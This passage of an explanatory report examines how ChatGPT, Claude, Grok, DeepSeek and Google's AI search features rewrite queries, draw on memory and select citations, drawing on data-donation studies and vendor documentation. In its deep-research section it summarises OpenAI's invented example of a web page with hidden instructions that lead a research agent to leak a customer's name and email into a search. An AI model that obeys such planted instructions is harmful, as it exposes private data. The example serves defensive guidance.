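Users can turn memory off in ChatGPT's settings so that it has no remembered diet or city to put in a query, though it can still estimate their location from their IP address. For a single conversation, they can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", but they have to do so before the conversation starts.

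Correcting a single fact takes more effort. Many users can read and edit a memory summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details, so a fact missing from the summary may still affect a search. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete it. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where the information first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps.

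ChatGPT also shows users some of the remembered information behind an answer. In January 2026, it began listing past chats as sources under answers that used them, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. On May 5, OpenAI began showing saved memories and other personal context as well, on all its consumer plans, according to the release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can open a listed item and, depending on its type, correct or delete it. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped an answer.

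If "lives in Leeds" appeared in that list, the woman in Glasgow could correct it and ask again. But the list appears only after the answer, and an answer with a link to an official page gives her little reason to check. OpenAI describes the items as context that helped personalise the response, without distinguishing memories that changed the search query from those that changed only the tone of the answer. If she sent a neighbour a link to the conversation, the neighbour would not see the list, because OpenAI leaves it out of shared conversations.

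Dash and colleagues propose stepping in before ChatGPT saves anything. Their Attribution Shield rewrites the user's question to make it less personal. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested it on about 36 questions, and human annotators judged nearly all the new versions more private and around nine in ten as useful as the originals.

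The automatic measurements are less encouraging, because rewriting the questions changed the answers more than removing the earlier conversation did. On a scale where 1 means the same as the original answer, answers to the rewritten questions scored about 0.6, while answers to the user's own question, asked without the earlier conversation, scored 0.79. The tool may keep some new facts out of memory, but it would not stop ChatGPT from adding a fact already stored there to a query.

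### Why this hinders an auditor

In the notation used earlier, q₁ = R(u, h, m, s), two people who type the same message u can get different first queries because ChatGPT has different memories m about them or because they are in different locations. Suppose two people ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day, and ChatGPT remembers that one of them has kidney disease. It might search for "daily ibuprofen kidney disease" for that person and "daily ibuprofen safety" for the other. The query that mentions kidney disease would be better for the person who has it, and the two people would read answers based on different pages.

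A new account has no memories, so an auditor could create two accounts that differ in only one memory and ask both the same question. The auditor would need to repeat the question because the model's output is partly random, and a single difference between the two searches would prove little. If "kidney" appeared in 15 of 20 searches from one account and in none from the other, the memory would almost certainly be the cause.

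Such a test shows what effect a memory can have, but only for one memory at a time. The 65 people in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 memories each. With 32 memories, each either present or absent, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. An auditor can test only a few of them and would have to guess which ones matter to real people.

Donated data would show the memories ChatGPT has stored about real users. But explaining a particular search requires the memory as it was when the search ran, and OpenAI's newer system keeps updating it. The method Dash and colleagues used may also work less well now, because it relied on the log entry ChatGPT leaves when it saves a memory during a conversation, and the newer system also builds memories in the background.

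Search marketers, who want their clients' pages to appear in ChatGPT's answers, try to read its search queries in the data it sends to the browser. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool, I Read The New Language It Speaks*, used eight questions and reports that OpenAI changed the format of these queries within four days. Willison discusses another firm's tracking in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (2026) and considers such reports credible hints of design changes that are otherwise invisible. The tracking suggested that ChatGPT had begun to limit many more of its searches to particular websites around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

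These reports are useful leads, but the firms behind them sell advice on how to appear in chatbots' answers, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed their findings. A method that depends on browser data can also stop working whenever OpenAI changes the format. And the queries from a marketer's account don't show which of another user's memories would have changed them.

### Deep research rewrites the whole task

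Ordinary search rewrites a question into short queries. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a long report, can rewrite the whole request before it searches at all. In OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, the company describes three steps:

1. An intermediate model asks the user questions to clarify the request.
2. An intermediate model combines the original request and the user's answers into a more detailed prompt.
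3. The research model receives this new prompt, searches and writes the report.

Soon after the feature launched in February 2025, the technology newsletter Platformer used it to request a report on news publishers and the Fediverse, a group of linked social networks. ChatGPT asked whether to write from the perspective of an older publisher or a digital-only one, and how technical to be, then produced a 4,955-word report in five minutes. The answers to such questions can change which pages the model searches for as well as how it writes about them.

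Developers can also use the research models through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. There, the first two steps do not happen unless the developer builds them. With W for the prompt rewriting and a for the user's answers to the clarifying questions, the difference looks like this:

```
ChatGPT:  u′ = W(u, a)    the research model receives u′
API:                      the research model receives u
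```

Suppose someone types "compare heat pumps for an old terraced house". In ChatGPT, the user might first answer the intermediate model's questions about budget and country. The rewritten prompt might then specify a comparison of air-source heat pumps under £12,000 for a solid-walled house in Scotland, with a table of running costs and a preference for official sources. Through the API, the research model would receive only the original eight words and would start researching without checking the country. The ChatGPT report might recommend three heat pumps and a Scottish grant, while the API report might explain how heat pumps work in old houses in general.

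An auditor might prefer the API because it returns a list of the searches and makes hundreds of tests easy to run. But the API leaves out two steps that ChatGPT performs, so the auditor would be testing a different task even with the same words. Developers can add their own versions of these steps. OpenAI provides sample instructions for both but does not say that ChatGPT uses them.

The guide describes research models based on o3 and o4-mini, with GPT-4.1 as an example of the intermediate model. Deep Research in ChatGPT has since switched models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported one such switch in February 2026, and OpenAI now says only that the feature uses its latest models. ChatGPT may still ask clarifying questions, but OpenAI has not said whether a separate model still rewrites the prompt.

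### Can users read the rewritten prompt?

OpenAI doesn't document any way for ChatGPT users to read the rewritten prompt. According to its current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can see a proposed research plan, the progress of the research, the sources used and an activity history. The plan may contain much of the same information as the rewritten prompt, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the two are related. Users who approve the plan therefore can't be sure they have approved everything the research model was told to do.

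The plan still gives users more control. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI began letting users create and edit it before the research begins, according to the release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). The same update also let users restrict the search to websites they trust, follow the research as it happens, and interrupt it to change its direction or add sources, according to a note at the top of OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

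When a user lists sites in the website control, ChatGPT searches only those sites unless "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search" is on. With it on, ChatGPT gives the listed sites more weight and also searches the rest of the web. Someone who wants only official information about heat pump grants can leave the setting off, but will then miss a newspaper report that the scheme has run out of money.

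Users have less direct control over private sources than they did in June 2026. At that time, according to OpenAI's help page, they chose which connected apps deep research could use. By November, eligible apps such as Google Drive were available automatically if the user's permissions and workspace settings allowed it. Users can still change the sources while the research is running.

A model that can read private files and search the web can put private information into a query. OpenAI's guide for developers gives an invented example in which a company's research agent reads a customer's record, then searches for public information about the customer's employer. One of the web pages contains hidden instructions to include the record in the next search. The agent follows them, and its next query contains the customer's name and email address.

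OpenAI recommends that developers do the public research first and then give the model the private data in a separate request, with web search turned off. It also suggests recording the searches and perhaps showing them to users. Its models have defences against such instructions, but OpenAI warns that no automatic filter catches every case.

### Gemini's research plan

When Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini assistant in December 2024, Gemini produced a multi-step plan for the user to approve before it began, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here* described. OpenAI introduced its editable plan about 14 months later.

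Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains the current process. The user enters a question, Gemini writes a plan, and the user can then select "Edit plan" to change it or "Start research" to go ahead. Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* advises people not to worry too much about how they word their first question, since they can adjust the plan afterwards. Users can also choose the sources, for instance by adding Gmail or by removing Google Search so that Gemini uses only their own files.

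Google's developer version works differently from its app, as OpenAI's does. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer version returns a plan for review only if the developer turns on collaborative planning. Otherwise it starts the research immediately. A company that builds a product on it therefore decides whether its users see a plan.

In both products, the user can catch a wrong assumption before the search if the plan states it. If the plan included "find grants for heat pumps in England", the woman in Glasgow would probably notice and change it. If it only said "find current grants", she would approve it, and the model could still add England because it chooses the search terms later.

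The finished report shows even less of what went wrong in a search. Willison wrote in *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) that readers can catch most invented claims by checking the references, but cannot easily spot what the searches missed. Being able to edit the plan helps if the user notices that the plan omits a whole subject. But if the plan includes grants and the search misses the Scottish one, she won't learn that it exists from either the plan or the references.

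## Four chatbots studied through their users' logs

Outside researchers can't see the memories and earlier messages behind a user's search, but the user can give them part of the record. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations shared by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and published their results in September 2026. Grok is made by xAI, and DeepSeek by a Chinese company of the same name.

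Users of different chatbots ask different questions, so a difference between two sets of logs may only reflect who uses each product. The researchers therefore also sent the same 1,000 prompts from the logs to every model through the four companies' APIs.

### What an exported log contains

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used exported conversations from four countries, describes a ChatGPT conversation as consisting of messages from the user, the assistant and tools. The chat window mainly shows the user's and assistant's messages, but an exported file can also include what the model and its search tool sent each other. Amani and colleagues extracted the search queries, result URLs and citations from these files, where the provider had included them, and matched each to the user's message.

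In the heat-pump case, the export might show the search query "heat pump grant England terraced house December 2026" beside the woman's message, "ok and is there still money for that?" It might also list pages that the search returned but the answer didn't link to. She could find all this herself, but she would have to request the file, wait for it and know what to look for. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export can take up to seven days.

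Asking users for these files is called data donation, and Dash and colleagues obtained the memories they studied this way. The procedure here came from *Bowling with ChatGPT*, in which Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) set the same minimum level of activity for their 300 ChatGPT users. They paid each user $5 for their conversations, and more for a survey and other files. Amani and colleagues added ten more ChatGPT users and about a hundred users of each of the other chatbots.

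| Chatbot | Users | Conversations | Turns | Turns with a web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 143,730 | 690,754 | 42,273 (6.1%) |
| Claude | 102 | 9,267 | 64,354 | 1,696 (2.6%) |
| Grok | 100 | 9,005 | 53,840 | 3,004 (5.6%) |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 36,020 | 1,730 (4.8%) |

A turn is one user message and the response to it. The percentages cover the whole period of the logs, during which the share of turns with a search rose on all four platforms. The share also varied by subject. On ChatGPT, travel questions led to a search much more often than health questions.

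Other ways of collecting conversations miss more of ordinary use. WildChat, a large public dataset, comes from a separate chatbot service whose users know that others will read what they write. Karnam and colleagues point out that about 95% of these users had only one conversation there. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers conversations from public share links, so it contains only conversations that people chose to publish.

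Researchers can also write software that operates the chat window. This lets them control the questions, but the terms of service may forbid it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used such software and limited it to 150 queries every three hours.

Donated logs also have gaps. Of the donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues, 61% were men and 63% were under 35. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) warns that people who finish the donation process may differ from those who give up, and that the contents of exports vary between platforms and over time. OpenAI's export leaves out deleted chats, and users of its Business and Enterprise plans can't request one themselves. A study of donated logs therefore provides little evidence about searches at work or conversations that people regretted and deleted.

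Other researchers can't check the logs either. Amani and colleagues published their code and some mock data, but the conversations are too personal to release, and the team has promised to delete them within three years of finishing the study.

### The decision to search

For the replays, Amani and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led ChatGPT to search and 500 that had not. They used only the first message of a conversation and excluded prompts with personal information. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

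The figure for GPT-5.3-chat is low even compared with the original logs, in which ChatGPT searched in response to 500 of these prompts. The replay doesn't reproduce what the donors' chatbots did, because the logs cover several years and many models, and the app gives its models instructions and memories that an API request may lack.

One model may search six times as often as another because of instructions in its system prompt or because training made it more likely to search. Amani and colleagues separated the two causes for three OpenAI models whose system prompts outsiders had extracted and posted online. They copied the passages about web search, put them into a common format and gave each model the others' instructions.

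These passages differ in tone as well as content. The o4-mini passage tells the model to "err on the side of over-browsing". The GPT-5.3-chat passage lists nine kinds of request that call for a search, but also several that do not, such as greetings and translations of text the user supplied. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
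|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini ran 478 searches instead of 634, a drop of about a quarter. That was still more than three times the 140 searches GPT-5.3-chat ran with the same instructions. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat's total rose only to 169.

With their own instructions, the two models are 494 searches apart. How much of that gap comes from the instructions depends on which change one makes first:

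```
instructions, then model:  140 → 169 → 634   (+29, then +465)
model, then instructions:  140 → 478 → 634   (+338, then +156)
```

The model accounts for 465 of the 494 searches (94%) by the first route and 338 (68%) by the second. Both routes support the researchers' conclusion that the instructions matter but the model's own tendency to search matters more. Users would therefore learn less from a published system prompt than they might expect. For example, GPT-5.3-chat had the longest list of reasons to search of the three passages, but it searched the least.

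The extracted prompts may not match what OpenAI used, and the researchers added the passages as developer instructions, which may not have replaced everything the models already received. Differences as small as 140 versus 145 could be due to chance. The experiment involved only OpenAI's models, so it can't explain why Claude searched for 825 prompts.

### Whether searching improved the answers

Amani and colleagues reran each model with search turned off on the prompts where it had chosen to search. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. The table gives each average score without search, then with it.

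| Model | Prompts | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 → 3.50 | 2.56 → 3.52 | 3.26 → 4.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 → 3.29 | 3.30 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.72 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 → 3.81 | 3.57 → 4.13 | 4.18 → 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 → 3.13 | 2.91 → 3.50 | 3.48 → 3.74 |

Search clearly helped GPT-5.3-chat and DeepSeek. It made Grok's answers more accurate and complete, though the change in relevance was too small to rule out chance. Claude's answers became more complete but slightly less factual and less relevant.

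Each row of the table covers different prompts, so the table is not a ranking of search tools. GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 prompts, presumably those where it needed help most. Claude searched for 825, which must include many that it could already answer well, and a search can add little to a good answer except length and distraction. A comparison on the roughly 130 prompts that all four models searched would be fairer, but the published scores don't separate out those prompts.

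Factuality was higher still on prompts where the model chose not to search, averaging 3.97 for GPT-5.3-chat and 4.36 for Claude. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they can do without search. That may be right, but these prompts may also have been easier. To find out, the researchers would have had to make the models search on the same prompts and see whether the scores rose.

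The scores are rough. Three people rated a sample of 30 answers on a five-point scale, and the judge model's factuality score came within one point of their median only 67% of the time. The three raters agreed with one another on factuality barely more than they would have by chance.

Random errors largely cancel out over 825 prompts, but a consistent bias would not. The judge's prompt contained only the question and the answer. If the judge had no access to current information, it might have marked correct but recent facts as false, which would lower the factuality scores of answers that used search. Claude's loss of 0.12 points in factuality is small enough that such a bias could explain it, but GPT-5.3-chat's gain of 0.69 is harder to attribute to judging errors.

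### Shorter queries from long conversations

In the donated logs, nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the models' search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Those queries were still long by the standards of web search, where people traditionally type two to four words.

ChatGPT almost never searches for the user's exact words. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent ChatGPT 80 questions and recorded the data returned to the browser. A query matched the question exactly in 5.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 Instant. None of the queries they could observe from GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.4 Thinking matched exactly.

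Half of these questions were in Chinese, and the rewriting often changed the language too. With GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT searched only in English in more than two thirds of the runs on Chinese questions. A Chinese speaker asking about China might then get an answer based mainly on English pages, even if the answer is in Chinese.

Amani and colleagues traced where the words in the queries came from. In a first query, about 80% of the words matched something in the conversation history and 30% matched the latest message, with some words appearing in both. One would expect more matches with the history when users write messages like "ok and is there still money for that?", where the subject lies several turns back. But a long conversation contains many words, so some matches will be accidental.

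The researchers counted a word as the model's own knowledge if it matched neither the conversation nor earlier results. If the log does not include the user's stored memories, "England" in the heat-pump query would count as the model's knowledge, even though it came from a memory about Leeds. They say they did not study personalised memory in depth.

The paper's main text describes later queries as drawing more and more on earlier results, but the platform breakdown in its appendix shows this mainly for Grok. On ChatGPT and Claude, earlier results contributed only marginally, and most of the query words still came from the conversation. Ning found much more overlap with earlier results, but studied different agents and counted overlap differently.

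Queries also became more specific from one round to the next. A judge model scored each query for how precisely it stated a time, a place and a named thing. On the scale for things, "laptop" scores 1 and "Dell XPS 15" scores 4. One measure counted a step as 1 if the new query was more specific and as 0 otherwise, so it shows how often queries narrowed but not how often they widened.

The traces that Jiang and colleagues recorded show the same pattern without relying on a judge. GPT-5.4 Thinking limited 25% of its first-round queries to a particular website, compared with 55% of later ones. The share with an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from 1% to 23%. Narrowing helps if the first round found the right subject, but in the heat-pump case it would have led the model to more pages about England.

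ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one, read the results and then sent the next. When the researchers used the APIs, only GPT-5.3-chat still sent queries in parallel, perhaps because the apps give their models different instructions about how to search.

### Websites each search system favours

Each query in the logs returned about 14 addresses on ChatGPT, 9 on Claude and Grok, and 5 on DeepSeek. These lists are short, so it matters a great deal which websites tend to appear on them.

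Reddit and YouTube led the results on ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high on DeepSeek, but Amani and colleagues report that both were absent from Claude's. (One general sentence in their appendix lists Reddit among the leading sites on all four platforms, but the comparison that follows mentions it only for ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek.) Claude's results included more programming sites, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network and shopping site, was prominent on DeepSeek and absent from the other three.

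Some of this comes from differences between the users. If Claude's donors ask more about code, more of their results will come from coding sites. But the lists also differed in the replays, which used identical prompts, so the search systems must differ too.

The study gives no reason for Reddit's absence. Reddit might block the search system, Anthropic might exclude Reddit, or the company that supplies the results might not cover it. Fortune (2025) reported that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic copied users' comments to train Claude, which Anthropic disputes. A federal judge sent the case back to California state court on March 30, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The suit concerns training, so it may have nothing to do with which pages Claude's search returns.

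Someone who asks ChatGPT which heat pump is quietest may get an answer that draws on owners' complaints on Reddit, while Claude would have to rely on manufacturers, magazines and other forums. Either set of sources could be better for a given question, but people who use only one chatbot can't easily notice what its search leaves out.

The ten most common websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results in the logs and 48% in the replays. For Grok, the figures were 32% and 29%. GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 prompts in the replays, so a few topics could have had a large effect on which websites were most common.

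The pages cited in answers came from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but they measured authority with Tranco, which ranks websites by popularity. A local council's little-known page might be the best authority on a local grant and still rank far below a newspaper.

### From 43 results to four citations

The averages in the logs give a picture of one ChatGPT search:

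```
3.07 queries × 14.06 addresses per query ≈ 43 addresses
addresses cited in the answer            ≈ 4
```

Amani and colleagues report that ChatGPT cites 13.3% of what it finds, rather than the roughly 9% given by dividing 4 by 43, because the figures cover different sets of turns. The 43 addresses are an average over the roughly 15,700 turns whose logs include the search queries. The citation rate covers nearly all of the 42,000 turns with a search, which averaged only 28.4 addresses.

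The citation rate also excludes the roughly 5% of cited addresses that were not among the results. Without them, an average answer cited 3.8 of 28.4 results, or 13.3%.

If both averages count addresses in the same way, the turns without recorded queries had only about 20 addresses each. The turns with the most complete logs were therefore not typical, and the calculation with 43 addresses describes them better than it describes ChatGPT as a whole.

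An average over several years does not describe any one model. The citation rate was 17.5% for GPT-4o and 7.8% for GPT-5.2. The number of queries per answer varies even more. Jiang and colleagues counted 1.06 with GPT-5.3 Instant, 1.45 with GPT-5.5 Instant and 11.82 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They used a smaller set of questions for GPT-5.4, but the questions alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

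Citation rates differed between chatbots, and between each company's app and its API:

| Company | Results cited, donated logs | Results cited, API replays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| xAI | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | – |

When Grok searched in the logs, it retrieved about 41 results per answer on average and cited 0.7 of them. Grok-4.3 cited 5.7 through the API. Older models and different questions may explain part of the gap, but a researcher who tested only the API would have got a very different impression of how often Grok's users see a source.

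Few of the cited addresses appeared to be invented. The researchers classed an address as invented if it produced a "not found" error and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 2% of the search results that ChatGPT cited were invented. That figure may be too high, because these addresses came from a search system, and some were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them.

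### Claims that no cited page supports

Amani and colleagues also checked whether the citations support the answers' claims. A model split each answer into single claims. A judge model then compared each claim with the text of the web pages, starting with the citation directly after the claim, then the answer's other citations, then the results that the answer did not cite. The citation directly after the claim supported between 30% and 46% of claims, depending on the chatbot and on whether the answers came from the logs or the replays.

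On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. For another 15% to 20% or more, the researchers found no support in any of the pages.

They see a possible failure to give credit in the first group, which is a reasonable concern. If a sentence in an answer comes from a newspaper's reporting but the answer links only to other sites, the newspaper gets no readers or recognition, and the user can't check the sentence by following the links.

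But a page can support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. For example, an answer might state that heat pumps run on electricity. This fact may be missing from the cited page about grants but appear on an uncited page from a manufacturer. The model learned it in training, though, and would have written it without either page.

Such coincidences become likely when there are many uncited pages. For example, each page might have a 2% chance of stating a well-known fact, independently of the others. An answer with 43 results and 4 citations has 39 uncited pages.

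```
at least one of 4 cited pages states it:     1 − 0.98⁴  ≈ 8%
at least one of 39 uncited pages states it:  1 − 0.98³⁹ ≈ 55%
```

These percentages are only an illustration, because real pages answer similar queries and so are not independent. But they show why a large share of claims could match only uncited pages even if the model had used none of those pages. The effect should be strongest for Grok's app, because it cites so few of its results.

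How the researchers obtained the pages adds more doubt. They downloaded the text from each address themselves, but the logs don't show how much of it the model read. In the earlier notation, they compared claims with whole pages from D, while the model saw only the context C, after the filter F had removed most of the text. A supporting sentence at the foot of a page may never have reached the model. A page may also have changed between the chatbot's search and the researchers' download, which could have added or removed support for a claim.

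To settle the question, researchers would have to remove a page from the context and check whether the claim disappears. They can't do this with the donated logs, because nobody can rerun a past conversation with the same results and one page missing. But they can use the logs to find claims worth testing, particularly unusual ones, such as an exact figure that appears on a single uncited page, because such a match is much less likely to be an accident.

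Amani and colleagues suggest that the claims without any support may come from the model's training, but the model could also have calculated a figure, drawn a conclusion from two pages or repeated something the user had said. The log may also leave out pages the model read, which would make claims from those pages look as if they came from training. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) warns that some companies, OpenAI in particular, seem to trim the list of pages before handing it over.

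These claims were less accurate. A judge with web search gave ChatGPT's claims an average factuality score of 3.47 out of 5 when the citation beside them supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited result did, and 2.84 when nothing did. The first two scores are too close to separate with confidence. The third is clearly lower, but that doesn't prove that search would have corrected the unsupported claims, because pages are also less likely to support a claim that is false.

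People agreed with the judge's decisions about support in 93% of a sample of 30 cases, but the three annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.17. Kappa can be low when nearly all cases have the same answer. The sample is also too small to show how the judge handles difficult cases.

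### Steps missing from the logs and the replays

The logs that Amani and colleagues studied lacked the search systems' ranking methods and the models' full reasoning, so even a complete export does not fully show how a model made its decisions. DeepSeek's exports also omitted the wording of the queries, so the researchers left DeepSeek out when they traced where query words came from.

The sample limits the results in other ways. Most of the material is in English, 84% of the conversations come from ChatGPT, and people who use an assistant inside another product are missing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), also based on donated exports, could not include people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini. It studied ChatGPT because the built-in export provides a full, dated history.

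Replaying prompts let the researchers control the questions, but it lost the personal context. They reasonably excluded prompts with personal information, since they were about to send the prompts to four companies, but this removed many of the questions where memory and location would have mattered most. The heat-pump question would also have been excluded because the replays used only opening messages, and she asked it after ten minutes of conversation.

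Jiang and colleagues tested how closely an API can reproduce what ChatGPT's users see, using GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. They asked each of 80 questions 20 times in ChatGPT and 20 times through the API, and also collected up to five pages of Google results. The API and Google results combined contained only 28% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5.3, and 26% of those it cited with GPT-5.5. These citations include supporting pages that ChatGPT does not always display separately, so the match with visible links might be somewhat different.

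Part of the mismatch is ordinary variation. When ChatGPT was asked the same question twice, the two sets of results shared only about 30% of their combined addresses. Websites varied less than individual pages, and the API and Google results together included about half of the websites that ChatGPT cited. An auditor can therefore use an API to learn roughly which sites a chatbot relies on, but would need the user's log to find out which pages it used for a particular answer.

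## Google: hidden sub-queries and unlisted sources

ChatGPT users can request a file that may contain the model's search queries. For Google's AI search features, outsiders have had to rely on the company's documentation, interviews with its staff, and the data sent to the browser with an answer.

### Three features

An AI Overview is a summary that sometimes appears above the links on a Google results page. Users can't turn the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after a search they can select the Web filter, which shows only links. AI Mode has its own tab, always writes an answer and accepts follow-up questions. In May 2026, Google said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users.

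Google launched Web Guide as an experiment in July 2025. It sorts links into themes, and a language model writes an introduction and a summary of each page.

| Feature | Where it appears | When it appears | Number of pages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Above the usual links | When Google's systems decide that a summary would add something | Not stated |
| AI Mode | In its own tab | When the user opens it | Not stated |
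| Web Guide | In place of the usual links | On some searches by US users who have joined the experiment | Printed on the page |

All three can use query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model might then search for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". Each sub-query can return pages that a search for the original question would not.

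### How many sub-queries?

Google's staff have described very different numbers of sub-queries for two search features. Nikola Todorovic, who leads a search engineering team, described AI Overviews as "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs" on a Google podcast that Search Engine Journal transcribed. Robby Stein, a vice president for Search, said that Deep Search can send dozens or even hundreds of queries, according to Search Engine Journal.

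The largest figure for sub-queries comes from Nick Fox, the senior vice president whose division includes Search. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online marketing, Fox said that AI Mode breaks a request into "tens, maybe hundreds, maybe even thousands" of sub-queries. He was speaking in April 2026 on Bernard Marr's podcast, in the episode *The Future Of Google Search, Maps And AI Agents*.

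That range is too wide to be much use for estimating a typical question. In Fox's example, a search for a table for two in San Francisco on a Friday night, AI Mode checked OpenTable, Yelp, Resy and other booking sites. If Fox counted every check of a restaurant as a sub-query, the total could reach the hundreds, while the question about weeds might need only three. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues counted about 12 queries per answer with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some AI Mode answers may involve a hundred times as many, but nobody outside Google can check.

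Fan-out could have helped the woman in Glasgow, whose assistant started from a single query about England. If it had sent ten queries at once, one might have been about Scotland. But in AI Mode, she could not have seen the queries to check.

### From search results to links

In November 2026, Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which explains how it chooses the links in AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the main steps:

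1. For an AI Overview, Google's systems check that the ranked results for the user's query are relevant, then give the model snippets from those pages.
2. The model may run one or more related searches.
3. It writes an answer from the results, then links to pages that support what the answer says.
4. The systems decide which of these links to show, and how. They consider relevance and quality, but also the layout of the page and the diversity of the sources.

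In the last step, Google may leave out a link to a relevant page because the layout has no room for it or because the other links already come from similar sites. A missing link therefore doesn't prove that the model never read the page.

It is also unclear how much of each page the model reads. The November document mentions only snippets, while Todorovic mentioned snippets, titles and "additional context" from the pages. Google's guide says its systems review specific information from the pages. In the heat-pump case, the line about Scotland was at the foot of a page, so a snippet from higher up would not have included it.

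### What Google does not publish

Google does not publish the sub-queries for AI Overviews and AI Mode, how many it ran for a given question, or how it merges their results. The merging method can determine which pages the model reads. Suppose a guide to weedkillers comes first for "best herbicides for lawns" but does not appear in the results for the other two lawn queries, while a general lawn-care guide comes second for all three. One possible rule ranks pages by their best position in any list, which puts the weedkiller guide ahead. Another divides 1 by the page's position in each list and adds up the results, which puts the general guide ahead, with a score of 1.5 against 1.

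```
                    best position    sum of 1/position
weedkiller guide    1                1/1             = 1.0
lawn-care guide     2                1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5
```

The first rule puts the weedkiller guide on top, and the second puts the lawn-care guide there. If the model had sent only the query about herbicides, the weedkiller guide would have come first under both rules, by 1.0 to 0.5 under the second. Both rules are invented, and Google's real method is probably more complicated. But even someone with all three lists of results could not work out what the model read without knowing the rule.

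AI Mode can also use personal information from Gmail and Google Photos if users allow it, through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Fox told Marr about asking which ski goggle lenses to use in poor light. According to PPC Land, AI Mode found a years-old email with a gift receipt that listed two sets of lenses, then checked the weather where Fox was skiing. Since January 2026, icons in AI Mode have shown which apps contributed to an answer. If AI Mode had inferred from an old gas bill in Gmail that the woman lived in Leeds, a Gmail icon might make her suspicious, but it would not show her which sub-queries mentioned England.

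Website owners get more information than users do, but it is about traffic. Search Console shows them how often AI answers linked to their pages. It has also included clicks since around the start of December 2026, as Schwartz reported in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*. Google's guide says the tool groups the searches people made before the site appeared in an AI answer, but it does not mention any report on the model's sub-queries. Because the figures count links, a page the model read but did not link to would presumably not appear in them.

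### What reached the browser in February and July

The French search-marketing agency RESONEO built a browser extension that records the data Google sends to the browser, and describes the results in *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026). The agency has a commercial interest in the subject because its clients want to appear in Google's answers. Its July findings on sub-queries rest on only 16 captures, each a recording of one results page.

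In February 2026, the extension could read a list of source addresses behind an AI Overview, including some that Google did not display. RESONEO used the list to infer which sources Google had kept, dropped or added before it showed the answer. This reconstruction from data in the page's code gave outsiders some idea of what Google had left out.

By July, Google had stopped sending the list. The addresses still in the data for AI Overviews matched the displayed citations one for one. Google may have wanted to hide the other addresses, or its engineers may have redesigned the page and dropped data the browser didn't need.

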